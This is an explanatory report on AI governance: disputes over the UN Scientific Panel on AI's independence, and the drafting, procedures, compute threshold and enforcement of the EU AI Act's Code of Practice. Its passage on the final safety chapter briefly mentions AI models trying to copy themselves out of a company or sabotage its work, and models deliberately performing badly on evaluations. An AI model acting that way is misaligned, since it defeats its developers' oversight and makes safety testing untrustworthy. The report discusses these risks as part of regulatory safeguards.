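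The disagreement was about the policies, and nobody appears to have objected publicly to a co-chair advocating. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance. Canada was one of 20 countries that had called for stronger oversight in a joint statement the day before, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, Xinhua reported. He asked for common standards and incident reporting, which are much weaker measures than licensing.

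The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) offers a useful standard, although it does not bind the AI panel. Under the policy, a conflict of interest exists when someone could secure a "direct and material gain" from what a report concludes, but holding a view one believes to be correct is not a conflict. Bengio's advocacy of licensing is therefore not a conflict by this standard. His position as co-president of LawZero needs a closer look, because he also asked the Council for joint work on AI that is "safe by design", which is what LawZero is trying to build. LawZero is a nonprofit, so personal gain is not obvious, but members of scientific panels normally declare this kind of interest.

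The more practical risk is to the Panel's reputation. A government that opposes licensing now has a reason, fair or not, to suspect that the 21 September brief was meant to build support for the 23 September speech. Bengio's separation of evidence from policy was supposed to prevent that suspicion.

### Disputes over independence

Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that four of the Panel's 40 members work primarily for large American technology firms. He doubts that the UN can shield the Panel from the industry's influence, since some of these firms have been accused of suppressing research by their own employees.

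Every member of the Panel serves in a personal capacity and has promised, as a UN "expert on mission", to take no instructions from any government or other source. That promise does little about members' sympathies or shareholdings. But much of the knowledge about frontier models is held inside AI companies, and excluding everyone who works there would deprive the Panel of expertise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a compromise in which the Panel would admit experts with industry ties, but no more than three to a working group.

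The lack of published rules is harder to defend. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they adopted a resolution that Oweke calls vague and that has no process for setting rules of procedure. The climate and biodiversity bodies had plenaries of member states to decide such rules, including conflict-of-interest policies.

A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) listed what they thought was missing in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The Panel had not explained how it made decisions when members disagreed, and had published no declarations of interest. It named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended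 creating the Panel.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. They wrote that this emphasis mirrored the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. They named nobody, but the description fits Bengio. The Panel devoted whole chapters to human rights, children and languages, so the imbalance is smaller than the criticism implies. But unless the Panel explains how it ranked its topics, it cannot show that its members' interests played no part.

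A related complaint is about the Panel's sources. In flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a security blogger objected that the passage on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relied on two Anthropic pages and a blog post from Mozilla, which had worked with the model. The references confirm this. The Panel had warned that developers largely design the tests of their own systems, so it should at least have flagged the problem in that passage.

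Salvaggio (2026) argued instead, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had similarly told reporters that the technology was "not some God-given thing" but something people develop under rules they can change.

The most serious allegation came on 25 September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation is headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, but the UN does not appear to have published that acknowledgment itself. The allegation in the headline and summary is against the Panel as a whole and does not name Bengio, so it is no basis for accusing him personally.

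When the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced its September brief, four days before Ahmed's article, it stated that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. This is the UN's clearest public statement on the Panel's independence. It answers one question that Tucker and colleagues had raised, whether officials or governments filter the reports, but it does not address donors and leaves the questions about money and members' interests open. Those questions matter more for a panel that had just passed judgment on OpenAI.

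### The 2027 report

The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Before then it may publish more briefs, and it has listed the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work as possible subjects. It has also offered to take on new tasks from member states. If states take up Guterres's call in Barbados, the 2027 report could reach them while they are still negotiating a framework.

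## Drafting rules: the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Some models carry *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their providers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify which tests are good enough or which safeguards a company needs, but the Code supplies much of that detail.

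### Who wrote it and who decided

According to the European Commission, the AI Office invited model providers, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics to join the drafting in the summer of 2024. About 1,000 stakeholders took part through four working groups and workshops, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025.

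Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs then had three weeks to address 354 responses in a second draft. The chairs admitted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they might not yet have reached some of the passages they left unchanged. The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025, but the chairs delivered it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

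A chair's formal job was to synthesize what participants submitted. Companies, campaigners and academics sent hundreds of submissions, so the chairs and vice-chairs had to choose between them when they wrote the text on what providers have to do. The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, decided who was eligible to take part and supplied legal advice. It also left several questions to the Commission's own guidance, including who counts as a provider and how far the rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model.

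### What Bengio's group wrote

Bengio's Working Group 3 dealt with what a company should do once it has found a risk. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the group's part covers safety and security measures, the report a company writes about each model, and the decision whether to go ahead. Its work is harder to identify in the final version, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, because three working groups merged their sections there.

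| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Company describes measures in proportion to the risk | Six examples to consider | Measures must withstand attempts to get around them; eight examples |
| Security | No set level | Level "SL3" on a scale from the research organization RAND; higher levels encouraged against state attackers | Company sets its own goal, covering at least insiders and capable non-state attackers |
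| Going ahead with a model | Company sets its own conditions; a cost-benefit analysis can justify proceeding | Company sets its own conditions; no mention of cost-benefit analysis | Company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |
| Numerical targets | None yet | Several, such as security controls on 100% of copies of unreleased models | None |

In the drafts, companies promised to describe how they would decide whether to proceed despite risks, and the first draft let them justify a risky release by its benefits. The final Code is stricter, and its signatories promise not to proceed while they judge the risks unacceptable. The chairs also expanded the measures against insider threats, which covered employees and contractors in the second draft. The final version also covers AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company or sabotage its work.

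The security requirements became weaker on paper, though perhaps less so in practice. The final chapter no longer requires the RAND level, but every company must still plan for a well-resourced non-state attacker from outside, as in the second draft. The chapter describes this attacker as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. Other changes weakened the requirements more clearly. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited outside party, while the final chapter requires outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. The final chapter also no longer lists unreleased "algorithmic insights", the know-how behind a model, among the things to protect.

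The deadline for reports also moved later. In the first draft, companies were to send the AI Office a report before the decision it concerned. Under the final Code, the report is due by the time of release, and a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one.

Little of this can be traced to Bengio alone, since the three groups' leaders took joint responsibility for the final chapter. However, the second draft added an optional safety measure that resembles his own research, "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" on a model's behavior, and it remained in the final text. The code does not include the licensing that he later asked the Security Council for. The first draft had companies state when a decision would need outside authorization, but in the second the drafters made clear that they were not requiring any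 such authorization.

### One model, from notice to release

Suppose a company is training a model that it expects to be among the most capable on the market. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk. At least two weeks before release, it must also have approved a framework that explains how it manages such risks. The assessment then goes as follows:

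1. The company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. It writes scenarios for each one, such as criminals using the model to attack a hospital network.
2. It analyzes them. Its own staff and, in most cases, independent evaluators test the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. They must guard against a model that deliberately performs badly. The drafters thought at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
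3. It judges whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results, plus a safety margin, with risk tiers that it has defined in advance. Say the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided, and the company's framework allows this only with safeguards it does not yet have. The risk is then unacceptable.
4. It holds back the release and adds protection. It might train the model to refuse such requests, filter what goes in and out, and limit access to vetted users. It might also make the model harder to steal.
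5. It reassesses the model, starting again from the first step, and checks whether the new safeguards survive deliberate attacks. Say they do.
6. It reports to the AI Office and releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

After release, the company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. If one of its models is involved in a serious incident, the company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

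The procedure's main weakness is in the third step, where the company both defines the tiers and decides whether its model passes. The AI Office can read the company's reasoning and challenge it, but the company does not need the Office's approval to release the model.

### The compute threshold

A model with systemic risk is one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

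A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the text and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. Take a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters:

- With 15 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.
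- With 20 trillion tokens, it takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above it.

The threshold is about 16.7 trillion tokens. Training on a third more text is unlikely to turn an ordinary model into one of the world's most advanced, but it triggers the presumption and, with it, the whole procedure above.

This mattered little when only a few models exceeded the threshold. But the threshold is fixed while the most advanced models keep improving, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers. Weeks of testing and outside evaluators are a modest expense for a company at the frontier. A smaller company whose model does nothing new would find them much harder to justify, and the AI Office would have to spread its few specialists over many more reports. The chairs had warned from the first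 draft onward that a larger number of providers might require a tiered system.

In a statement published with the final chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs of the three safety groups therefore asked the Commission to keep the scope narrow. It could raise the threshold, create a quick way for companies to contest the presumption, consider thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks at the frontier. However, a higher threshold could miss a dangerous model trained unusually efficiently. Thresholds based on capabilities also have a drawback, because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts but not its capabilities.

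The Commission has responded only in part. It issued guidelines on key concepts to accompany the Code, and in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* it describes the safety chapter as relevant only to a "small number of providers". The chairs understood the chapter the same way, but the 10^25 presumption still appears to be in place.

### The chairs' other requests

The chairs also told the European Commission what it would need to enforce the chapter. Their most concrete request was for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, with higher pay and faster recruitment on the model of the UK's AI Security Institute. A year later the AI Office had 145 staff, 38 of them in the safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission had proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027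 budget. Even if all of them joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, 24 fewer than the chairs requested.

The AI Office now has the dedicated whistleblower channel the chairs requested, alongside channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build on others' models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The chairs had also asked that people who use the whistleblower channel get the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including deadlines for a response, but the channel does not by itself guarantee those rights.

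The chairs worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI, because its staff were always meeting urgent deadlines, so they asked for a foresight unit. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office's supervision, but neither is the in-house team the chairs described.

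To keep the Code current, they proposed a review about every two years, emergency updates in rare cases, and continuing guidance in between. The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk and includes a checklist. It covers one of the ten commitments, and regular reviews would be a bigger step.

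Finally, the chairs asked the AI Office to work more closely with other countries, using what it learns from companies' reports. Outsiders cannot easily judge its progress because the reports contain confidential information.

### Disputes over the drafters and the text

In late 2024 members of the European Parliament questioned the Commission about its choice of chairs from outside the EU, of whom Bengio was one. The AI Office's stated criteria were expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, along with gender and geographic diversity. These criteria address conflicts of interest better than accountability. European voters have no power over a Canadian professor and little over a European one, but the Code gained official standing only when the Commission and the member states' AI Board found it adequate.

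The next complaint was that model providers had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, criticized the companies' privileged position. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that the providers would have to apply the Code. It promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, and in the last round the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that use the models.

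Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, recommended the finished Code to providers as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Her wording did not help defend the Code against the charge that companies got their way, but the drafts do not fully support that charge. The numerical targets and the RAND level disappeared, as a company might have wished, while the ban on proceeding with unacceptable risks became firmer.

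Companies' main complaint was that the Code was too burdensome. Meta refused to sign, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews (2025) reported. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the safety chapter but accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", which counts against the argument that the safety rules are the excessive part.

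Bengio's group had answered this kind of complaint in the second draft, arguing that companies should commit to an outcome and choose how to achieve it, because a fixed list of safety measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. This flexibility is also the best evidence for those who find the Code too weak, since a company that considers a high level of risk acceptable can comply and still release a dangerous model.

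The list of compulsory risks, which had six entries in the first draft, also shrank. By the final version, large-scale discrimination had become one of many examples for companies to consider, and the use of AI to automate AI research was no longer a separate risk. Matthias Samwald's group handled risk assessment, so this change is weak evidence about the work of Bengio's group.

### Signatures and enforcement

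The Commission named the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Its online list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 by September 2026, after eight small organizations had dropped off and one had joined. All the large developers that had signed were still listed, including Anthropic. xAI had still signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta had signed nothing, and none of the leading Chinese developers were on the list.

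Signatories expected signing to bring less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently.

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to companies about their duties but not punish them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says the Commission will still try technical discussions first. For models that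 were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027.

The powers took effect days after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). His complaint suggests that incident reporting was not yet giving European politicians early warning. It does not establish that OpenAI broke the Code's five-day reporting limit, which starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

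Researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, much as the chairs had.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way.

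Later EU law has not changed this timetable. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council approved the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The delays apply to AI systems used for particular purposes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained, while the package was still under negotiation, that they do not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, the kind the Code covers.
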